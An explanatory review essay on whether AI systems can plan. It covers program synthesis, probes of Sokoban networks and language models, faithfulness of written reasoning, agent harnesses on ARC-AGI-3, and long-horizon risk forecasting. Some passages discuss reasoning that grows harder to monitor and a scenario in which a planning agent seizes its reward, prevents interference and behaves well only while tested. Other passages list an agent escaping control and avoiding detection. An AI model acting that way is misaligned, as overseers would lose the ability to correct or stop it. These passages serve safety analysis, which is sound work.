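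A reusable program can cost much less than repeated calls to a language model. *ReaComp* (2026) reports a case from program synthesis, where the task is to write a program that fits given examples. Repeated calls to a model solved 68% of a set of hard tasks and cost about $58. A solver that a model had built for about $0.85 solved 75%, with no further model costs. The savings may not be the same for planning problems, but there too the cost of building a solver is spread over every instance it solves.

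Programs can also provide guarantees that direct planning lacks. A search algorithm such as A* finds an optimal plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. *LeanPlan* (2026) has language models write heuristics and proofs that they are admissible. If the proof is correct, the planner's guarantee holds regardless of the model's past accuracy.

Seipp, one of the researchers who compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with classical planners, takes a similar view. In the abstract of his 2026 talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, held at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, he wrote that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". Having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper, and uses much less energy.

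These are good reasons to prefer generated planners in practice, but they don't show that language models can't plan. Writing a useful heuristic for an unfamiliar domain also requires some understanding of it. Most of the successful tests have used fully specified problems, which suit classical planners best. Katz and colleagues give the example of a payment app in which an agent can't tell whether a payment is possible until the app responds. They say current methods for writing PDDL can't handle many such tasks, and they think policies are more promising because a program can gather information between actions.

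### Kambhampati's current position

Subbarao Kambhampati, who argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves, accepts that reasoning models can solve difficult problems but disagrees with the usual explanation of how they do it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he says "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model's solution to a famous mathematical problem.

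His working hypothesis is still "approximate retrieval", which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text a model writes before its answer makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, but it isn't a record of reasoning. He thinks models mostly learn from a growing set of examples, without learning the general algorithm, and can follow the steps only up to an "inference horizon". He says that models reached this limit on Apple's puzzles in 2025, and that newer models can follow more steps.

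*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on maze problems, the steps of an A* search for each maze, and the resulting path. A program could check whether the steps a model wrote formed a valid search, and valid steps were only loosely related to correct paths. The researchers then trained other models with the search steps swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem. Accuracy stayed high when all the steps were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped ones.

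This is a reason to be cautious about the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't recognise four of the disguised domains, because that evidence comes from the model's written reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also note that Google doesn't show users the model's actual reasoning tokens. If the visible text doesn't mention a domain, that is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it. However, the maze models were trained for a single task, and a large general-purpose model may behave differently.

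Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in how developers trained older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also thinks it is more productive to ask what models can do than to argue about how they do it.

The planning results don't settle the disagreement. Approximate retrieval explains why GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes when only the names changed. It explains less well why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, unless the model can retrieve a method from the structure of a problem alone. But a system that can select a suitable method from structure, adapt it to hundreds of new objects and carry it out correctly is doing much of what people mean by planning.

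## Evidence of planning inside neural networks

A valid plan does not show whether a system planned ahead or relied on familiar patterns. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a network that learned to reach goals in grids and tree-shaped mazes. The researchers tested whether the network used information about places along the route when choosing a move, and concluded that it did not rely on path planning.

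Researchers distinguish these cases by studying a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for saying that a network represents a plan. A simple model must be able to predict the network's future actions from its current activations, and changing those activations must change the later actions accordingly.

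Being able to predict a model's later outputs from its activations is not enough to show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict many of the later numbers from its activations, but counting in twos requires no planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several possible plans, estimating each one's outcome and selecting the best.

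### A Sokoban network that benefits from extra time

Guez and colleagues trained a network on their 900,000 generated Sokoban levels by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, but gave it no search procedure or model of the game's rules. The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board and passes information between nearby squares. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move.

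This network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A rival with a built-in method for simulating future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they made the agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. One would expect a planner to improve with extra computation, but complicated rules of thumb might too.

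### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and looked for plans in its activations. For every square, they asked in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it, and from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it.

They answered these questions with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers:

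1. The agent played 3,000 levels. The researchers recorded the network's activations and what the agent later did on each square.
2. Each layer holds 32 numbers per square. The probe learned to turn these into a score for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never) by taking weighted sums.
3. The researchers tested the probe on 1,000 other levels, taking the answer with the highest score as its prediction.
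4. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations.

A probe with 160 weights is too simple to solve Sokoban on its own. Probes that read the network's activations did much better than those that read the board, so the network must have computed information about its own future moves.

The predictions, when drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Often several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still, which helps explain why extra time raised the success rate.

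Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network on harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Most circles occurred within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved about 60% faster during them than at comparable times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to delay irreversible pushes until its plan was better.

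### Changing the plan

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed the activations for particular squares using the formula

g′ = g + w,

where g is the set of 32 numbers for a square and w is the set of weights that the probe had learned for one answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

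The next table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type. The agent had to walk the long way in the first type and push a box the long way in the second. The control used random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disrupting the short route. The learned weights still did better at every layer.

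These were specially designed levels with only two sensible routes. In ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in redirecting boxes in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when success meant being able to redirect the box in any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. They changed the activations at only one square at a time, so the rest still encoded the old plan, which may explain many of the failures.

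Their probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read altered the agent's actions in only 7% of cases. A network can therefore contain information about its future actions that has little influence on them. Bush and colleagues had much more success redirecting the agent, perhaps because they changed several squares and used simpler levels.

The evidence that the network searches is weaker. Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search from both ends at once, but they base this mainly on examples. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds competing plans at the same time and compares their values, though they have low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced how the network extends paths from boxes and goals, and described a form of backtracking. Whether this counts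 as search depends partly on whether revising a single plan is enough.

The network's planning also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to larger boards, and it solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training levels. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16 squares, no matter how much extra time it had.

### Words chosen in advance

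Language models are much larger than the Sokoban network, so it is harder to identify a plan inside them. Rhyming poetry is a convenient test because the last word of a line affects how the line should begin.

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

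Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" as the model wrote 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted word. The earlier words in the line usually changed to fit. After a line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

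The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always choose a word in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar behaviour in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both caused the model to write that word and shaped the words before it. In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time in such sentences, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Removing the features for words such as "accountant" made the successful models worse at choosing "an".

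The Qwen models planned less in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme of the second, but the words in between did not suit the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models could aim for a rhyme but seldom prepared for it far ahead. Claude may differ because it is more capable.

Solving a Blocksworld problem takes more planning than choosing a rhyme one line ahead, because each action must be legal and may affect many later ones. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained on valid plans in similar domains. Linear probes on the models' activations could predict whether an action was legal and whether certain facts held. Sometimes the activations distinguished legal from illegal actions even though the model's output probabilities did not. The models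 may therefore make some illegal moves because they fail to use information they already have. Recognizing legal actions is only one part of planning, and the probes do not show that these models look many actions ahead.

### Can transformers learn to search?

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed series of layers. Controlled training experiments show that transformers can learn search algorithms, but what they learn depends heavily on the training data.

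*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers to find routes through graphs, which are networks of connected points. With suitable training data, a small transformer learned to record the set of points reachable from each point, then merge these sets in successive layers. The distance it searched could grow exponentially with the number of layers. However, the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and making the model bigger did not help.

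In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyze a simplified transformer that must decide whether a route joins two points in a graph. With L layers, it can solve the problem exactly when every shortest route between two points in the graph has at most 3ᴸ connections, so two layers can handle up to nine. The model learns a correct algorithm if most training examples are within this limit, but if most exceed it, the model learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. In experiments, keeping the training examples within the limit led ordinary transformers to learn the exact algorithm too.

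A transformer that fails at search may be capable of it but have learned a shortcut instead. One that succeeds may also be using a shortcut, if the test happens to favour it.

### Does written reasoning show the search?

The maze experiments described earlier cast doubt on whether a model's written working shows how it found the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested models that wrote out the steps of an A* search of a 30-by-30 maze before giving a path. A* repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining.

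Models trained only on mazes and correct paths solved 10% of new mazes without loops. Adding correct search steps to the training data raised this to 80%. Adding search steps from unrelated mazes instead raised it to 83%, even though the steps this model wrote never formed a valid search of the maze it was solving. On mazes that could contain loops, the model trained on unrelated steps solved 89%, compared with 56% for the model trained on correct steps.

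Models trained on correct steps were also less consistent on harder mazes. In one experiment, 93% of correct paths on easy mazes followed a valid search, but only 52% did on the hardest. Further training with reinforcement learning raised another model's success rate from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81% to 43%.

The length of the working was not a reliable measure of effort either. Harder mazes almost always led to longer working on the type of maze used in training, but difficulty and length were unrelated on an unfamiliar type that the model could not solve. This is a reason to be cautious about Apple's finding that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

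One possible explanation is that the written tokens help the model compute even when their ordinary meaning is irrelevant. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that they carry the state of a calculation from one token to the next. On this view, a token could hold information that the model uses but a human reader would not recognise.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. The model estimated the total along one pathway and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the usual school method of carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, so it is not quite the same as reasoning written beforehand, but it shows that a model's plausible account of its own computation can be wrong.

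The content of written steps can still matter. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models trained on school mathematics problems. On problems with 23 operations, 32% of correct answers came with invalid working, compared with 0.5% on problems with 15 operations. Yet training on clean, valid working substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in the training data.

### Planning without written steps

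A model may do some of its planning without writing it down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much of this unwritten planning several models could do. They used star-shaped graphs, with branches of equal length leading out from a central point. The model received the connections and the end point of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch immediately. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model had to trace the right one back from its end.

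A small transformer trained from scratch could learn to do this on branches three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in the prompt. Learning the method was apparently harder than extending it to longer branches, since models trained on five-step branches could sometimes handle eight steps, but models trained directly on six to eight steps never did better than guessing.

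These limits are generous, because a model passed a level if it detectably beat chance with at least one number of branches. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward steps solved 20-step problems, the longest in the test, after only 20 training updates. In this task, unlike in the mazes, writing out the relevant steps clearly helped.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect limits on planning inside the network. In a standard transformer, information moves through the layers in one direction, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the tokens the model writes. The length at which this happens depends on the model.

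The limit on what models can solve without writing any steps has risen quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times don't convert into a number of planning steps, but the increase suggests that results from GPT-5.4 may understate what newer models can do.

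OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to improved text prediction and to some changes in model design. One such change may be "recurrent depth", which Astra uses, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). It usually means passing information through the same layers several times before producing a token, much as the Sokoban network runs through its layers three times before each move. This lets a model carry out more steps that depend on earlier ones before it has to write anything.

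## Agents that act with tools and feedback

In most of the tests described so far, a model writes a complete plan and a validator checks it. An agent instead takes one action, receives the result and then chooses the next. Researchers use the term "harness" for the software that passes the model's actions to the environment, returns the results, and determines how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. Some harnesses also provide tools, such as a place to write and run programs.

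### Acting one step at a time

A model that writes a whole plan has to keep track of the state itself. In the three-block problem, it has to keep track of the fact that the hand is full after it picks up b. An agent doesn't have to, because the environment reports the new state after every action. The environment also rejects illegal actions, so the agent can try something else.

Feedback from the environment can greatly reduce the effect of small errors. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, 99% accuracy on each of the 255 moves gives only an 8% chance of success without correction. If every mistake were an illegal move that the environment rejected, and the agent tried again each time, it would always finish, after an average of about 258 attempted moves.

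Feedback is less useful when a mistake is a legal move. In Sokoban, an agent can push a box into a corner that isn't a goal square without any warning from the environment. It has to realise that the level is now unsolvable and, if the harness allows it, start again. In Blocksworld, an agent can reverse any action, but it can still move blocks around without getting closer to the goal.

### Whole plans and single steps in Blocksworld

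In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, three minutes to solve each of 102 Blocksworld instances from the International Planning Competition.

In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. If the plan was invalid, the model started again from the original prompt, with no information about the error. In the other, it used a simulator and could query the current facts and legal actions, take one action and receive the new state, or go back to the start. The researchers also ran two versions of the classical planner LAMA, one that stopped at its first plan and one that used the remaining time to search for shorter plans.

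| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, first plan only | 87 | 15 | 0 | – |
| LAMA, with improvement | 87 | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku 4.5, whole plan | 65 | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

Working step by step solved three more instances and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each method had only one run per instance, so a difference of three is too small to show that either method is better.

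The two methods differed more than their totals show. The step-by-step agent gave up on six instances because it judged them unsolvable, but the model solved four of these when it wrote whole plans. Given the totals, the agent must have solved at least seven instances that the whole-plan method failed to solve. For one of them, it found a valid plan of 186 actions, although both versions of LAMA had run out of time.

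Göbel and colleagues think the gain was small because the simulator's feedback showed whether an action was legal, but not whether it had brought the model closer to the goal. An agent that writes software gets more useful feedback, since a failed test can reveal an error that the agent hadn't noticed. To test this explanation, the researchers suggest adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, like the heuristics in classical planners.

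The whole-plan method was also a strong baseline because it could retry until a plan passed the validator. It made a median of 15 attempts on the instances it failed. Stechly and colleagues had already found that retrying with a reliable checker gave GPT-4 most of the benefit it got from feedback. Step-by-step planning might have a larger advantage over a whole-plan method limited to one attempt.

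On the 49 instances that all four methods solved, the model's plans were usually shorter than those of either version of LAMA. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling solutions from its training data. But Slaney and Thiébaux's simple Blocksworld methods produce plans close to the shortest possible without stored examples, so short plans are weak evidence of recall. Testing the model on unfamiliar domains would be more informative.

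### Games without instructions

Unlike the Blocksworld agent, which knew the rules from the start, a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover them. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this benchmark of 135 turn-based grid games in March 2026. The player can see the grid and the available actions, but gets no description of the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty.

People designed each game by hand, so replacements take more work to make than generated games would. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, with 183 levels in total, and uses a separate "semi-private" set for official scores.

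The score depends on completing levels and on using few actions. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The median excludes everyone who got stuck, which may be why OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

The best models of spring 2026 could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation studied 160 of their replays and found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.

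The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Breakout and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. This is an example of the retrieval that Kambhampati describes.

A model could complete a level while misunderstanding the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required understanding the actual rule, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

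These explanations rely partly on what the models wrote about their reasoning, which may not match how they chose their actions. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize used a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

### Scores for a model and its harness

Scores rose quickly over the next few months, but they came from different harnesses and different sets of games. In the table, "official" means the semi-private games.

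| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Official | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | Official | 0.18% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |
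| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Official | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Official | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

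OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores for its models, but both tests used the same model and games, so the result is good evidence that the harness made a large difference.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same standard setup for every developer to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But a common harness may still favor some models. *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of 138 tasks based on everyday uses of AI, found that models tended to do best in their own makers' harnesses.

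Since September, ARC Prize has reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The test cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter.

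Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best score with the Standard harness. So being able to build on earlier work mattered more than reasoning effort.

Reported figures differ most for Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), had raised the model's score from 30% to 100%. AVO saves earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory. A supervisor checks whether the agent seems stuck or is repeating itself, and can suggest another approach.

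The difference between the two percentages does not measure the effect of AVO alone, because the games and reasoning settings also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30% as the official score, while NVIDIA ran its system on the 25 public games. The public games may be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the official ones. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness.

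NVIDIA itself warns against attributing the difference to AVO. Another harness, VISTA, also completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5, taking 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624. A good harness seems to have mattered, but AVO's design was not essential for completing the games.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the Provider Adapter by December. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

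### Agents that write their own search programs

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

Katz and colleagues also recommend having a model write a planner, but Astra had to infer the rules from its observations, turn them into a program and correct the program when a prediction failed. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect the performance of the model and its tools together.

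Astra also planned efficiently without running programs. At its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent relying on trial and error would probably need many more. But the score counts only actions in the game, so Astra could reason at length between moves without penalty.

These results fill a gap in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, which used only domains that were public before the models existed. The models had not seen the official games, so they are much less likely to have succeeded by recalling known solutions, although these games could still share features with the public ones. The official games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world.

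### Everyday projects

Agents that master these games can still fail at ordinary work. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 projects collected from people with different backgrounds. The agents work in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and a project can take thousands of steps. Later stages depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. Programs check the final state, and other verifiers grade the work against a rubric with an average of 195 criteria per project.

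The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a widely used agent harness. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project.

The second result follows almost directly from the first. If a project had only five subtasks, and an agent completed each one independently 38.5% of the time, it would finish less than 1% of projects, so one would expect no complete successes in 32 attempts. An agent could also do most of a project well and still fail because of a few missed criteria.

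In a more informative experiment, agents attempted some of the same subtasks separately, with identical scoring. They did substantially better than they had on those subtasks within a project. The agents could therefore do some of the work that they had failed to do within the larger project.

An agent may fail a later subtask for at least two reasons. An earlier mistake may have left it with a wrong figure or a missing file, or the long history may have made it worse at the subtask itself, as Sinha and colleagues found when models without written reasoning had to keep a running total. The agent needs to check its work earlier in the first case, but may need a better way to store and summarise what it has done in the second.

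A long project also requires an agent to keep its work consistent. In a PDDL problem, the state is a complete list of facts that the simulator updates, but the facts relevant to a project may be scattered across emails, calendars and spreadsheets. An agent that changes the date of a trip has to remember that a hotel booking and a budget depend on that date.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a test with 300 tasks on computers, phones and the web, gives examples of how agents fail. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another confirmed five travel bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. Each action worked, so the software would not have reported an error. The agents would have noticed these mistakes only by comparing the results with the original request.

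These mistakes also show that actions in real tasks can be harder to undo than actions in most simulators. The Blocksworld agent could return to the starting position any number of times, but an agent that sends money twice may be unable to get it back. Agents doing real tasks therefore have to check what they have already done before they act.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. The three frontier models in *OS-Omni* did better than people on Linux, but the best results on iOS and macOS were 33.5 and 25.6 percentage points below human performance. An agent may therefore fail a project because of trouble with an unfamiliar interface more than because of the task's length.

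### What a model can do and what it does

An agent may also fail because it doesn't fully use an ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tried to measure this separately, defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal.

The test uses a version of Blocksworld with three to five blocks of different heights, between 5 and 10 centimetres. The agent can measure a block before stacking it, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The agent is told that the measurements are noisy and that it may take several.

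For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation of one measurement is 0.8 centimetres. Averaging k independent measurements divides this by √k, so 16 measurements reduce it to 0.2 centimetres. A model that knows how to average repeated measurements but measures each block only once will build a worse tower than it could.

The researchers first tested the necessary abilities in separate subtasks. They used the results to estimate how well each model would do on a combined task if it used those abilities fully, then compared the estimate with its actual performance. On this measure, a weak model that uses its abilities fully can score higher than a more capable model that doesn't.

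Most of the tested models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to agents of late 2026.

The measure assumes that a model can still use an ability in a long task if it showed that ability in a short subtask. If the model forgets a measurement or loses track of which block it has measured, its score will fall even if it is trying as hard as it can to reach the goal. The same uncertainty applies to HandsOffBench, where agents did worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks alone. The agents may have stopped too soon or skipped checks they could have made, or the longer task may have made their abilities less reliable.

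## Forecasting the risk from autonomous agents

No agent finished a whole project on HandsOffBench, though agents could do many of the parts. An agent with that weakness would also struggle to carry out a long harmful project alone. Developers and governments want to know how fast the weakness is disappearing. Much of their evidence comes from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Generated planning problems could fill some gaps in that evidence, if scores on them predict what agents do elsewhere.

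### Which harms depend on long plans?

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) makes the most direct case that planning ability is dangerous. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. If a developer trains an agent to get as much reward as possible in the long run, anyone who can switch it off or withhold the reward is an obstacle. A capable enough planner could conclude that the best plan is to take control of the reward and keep people from interfering, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

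Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing could rule this out. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to tempt it could be dangerous. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

Their scenario requires an agent that pursues a distant goal and can plan well enough to reach it against opposition. Planning tests measure an agent's ability to plan, but not whether it would pursue such a goal.

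Automated AI research also depends on long tasks. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for safety research to keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

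METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had.

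OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treated "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning a risk to study further. The framework's three main categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These risks depend to different degrees on an agent's own planning.

| Feared harm | Role of long-horizon competence |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes control and keeps operating | Large: it must obtain access, money and computing power, and avoid detection throughout |
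| AI automates AI research | Large for whole projects, smaller for the many short jobs within them |
| Intrusion into a well-defended network | Large if the agent works alone, smaller if a person directs each stage |
| Help with making a weapon | Small if a person does the planning and needs only missing knowledge |
| Fraudulent messages and deepfakes in bulk | Small: each item is a separate short task |
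| A costly error, such as a duplicate bank transfer | None required: one wrong action is enough |

A low planning score therefore gives no reassurance about the last three rows, and may give little about the first three if someone can break a long project into short tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that many large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

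Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate pieces probably won't fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. The system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi divided its task perfectly, but its designers already knew the rule for every move.

### How METR measures a time horizon

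A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs score the results.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. If it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
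2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

In a technical note, METR gives a formula that simplifies to

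p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls.

A hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 has a 1/2 chance of success on a four-hour task, because t/h is 1. Its 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/4)^0.6 = 0.25. Solving for t gives 4 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 0.4 hours (24 minutes).

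| Human time for the task | Hypothetical chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
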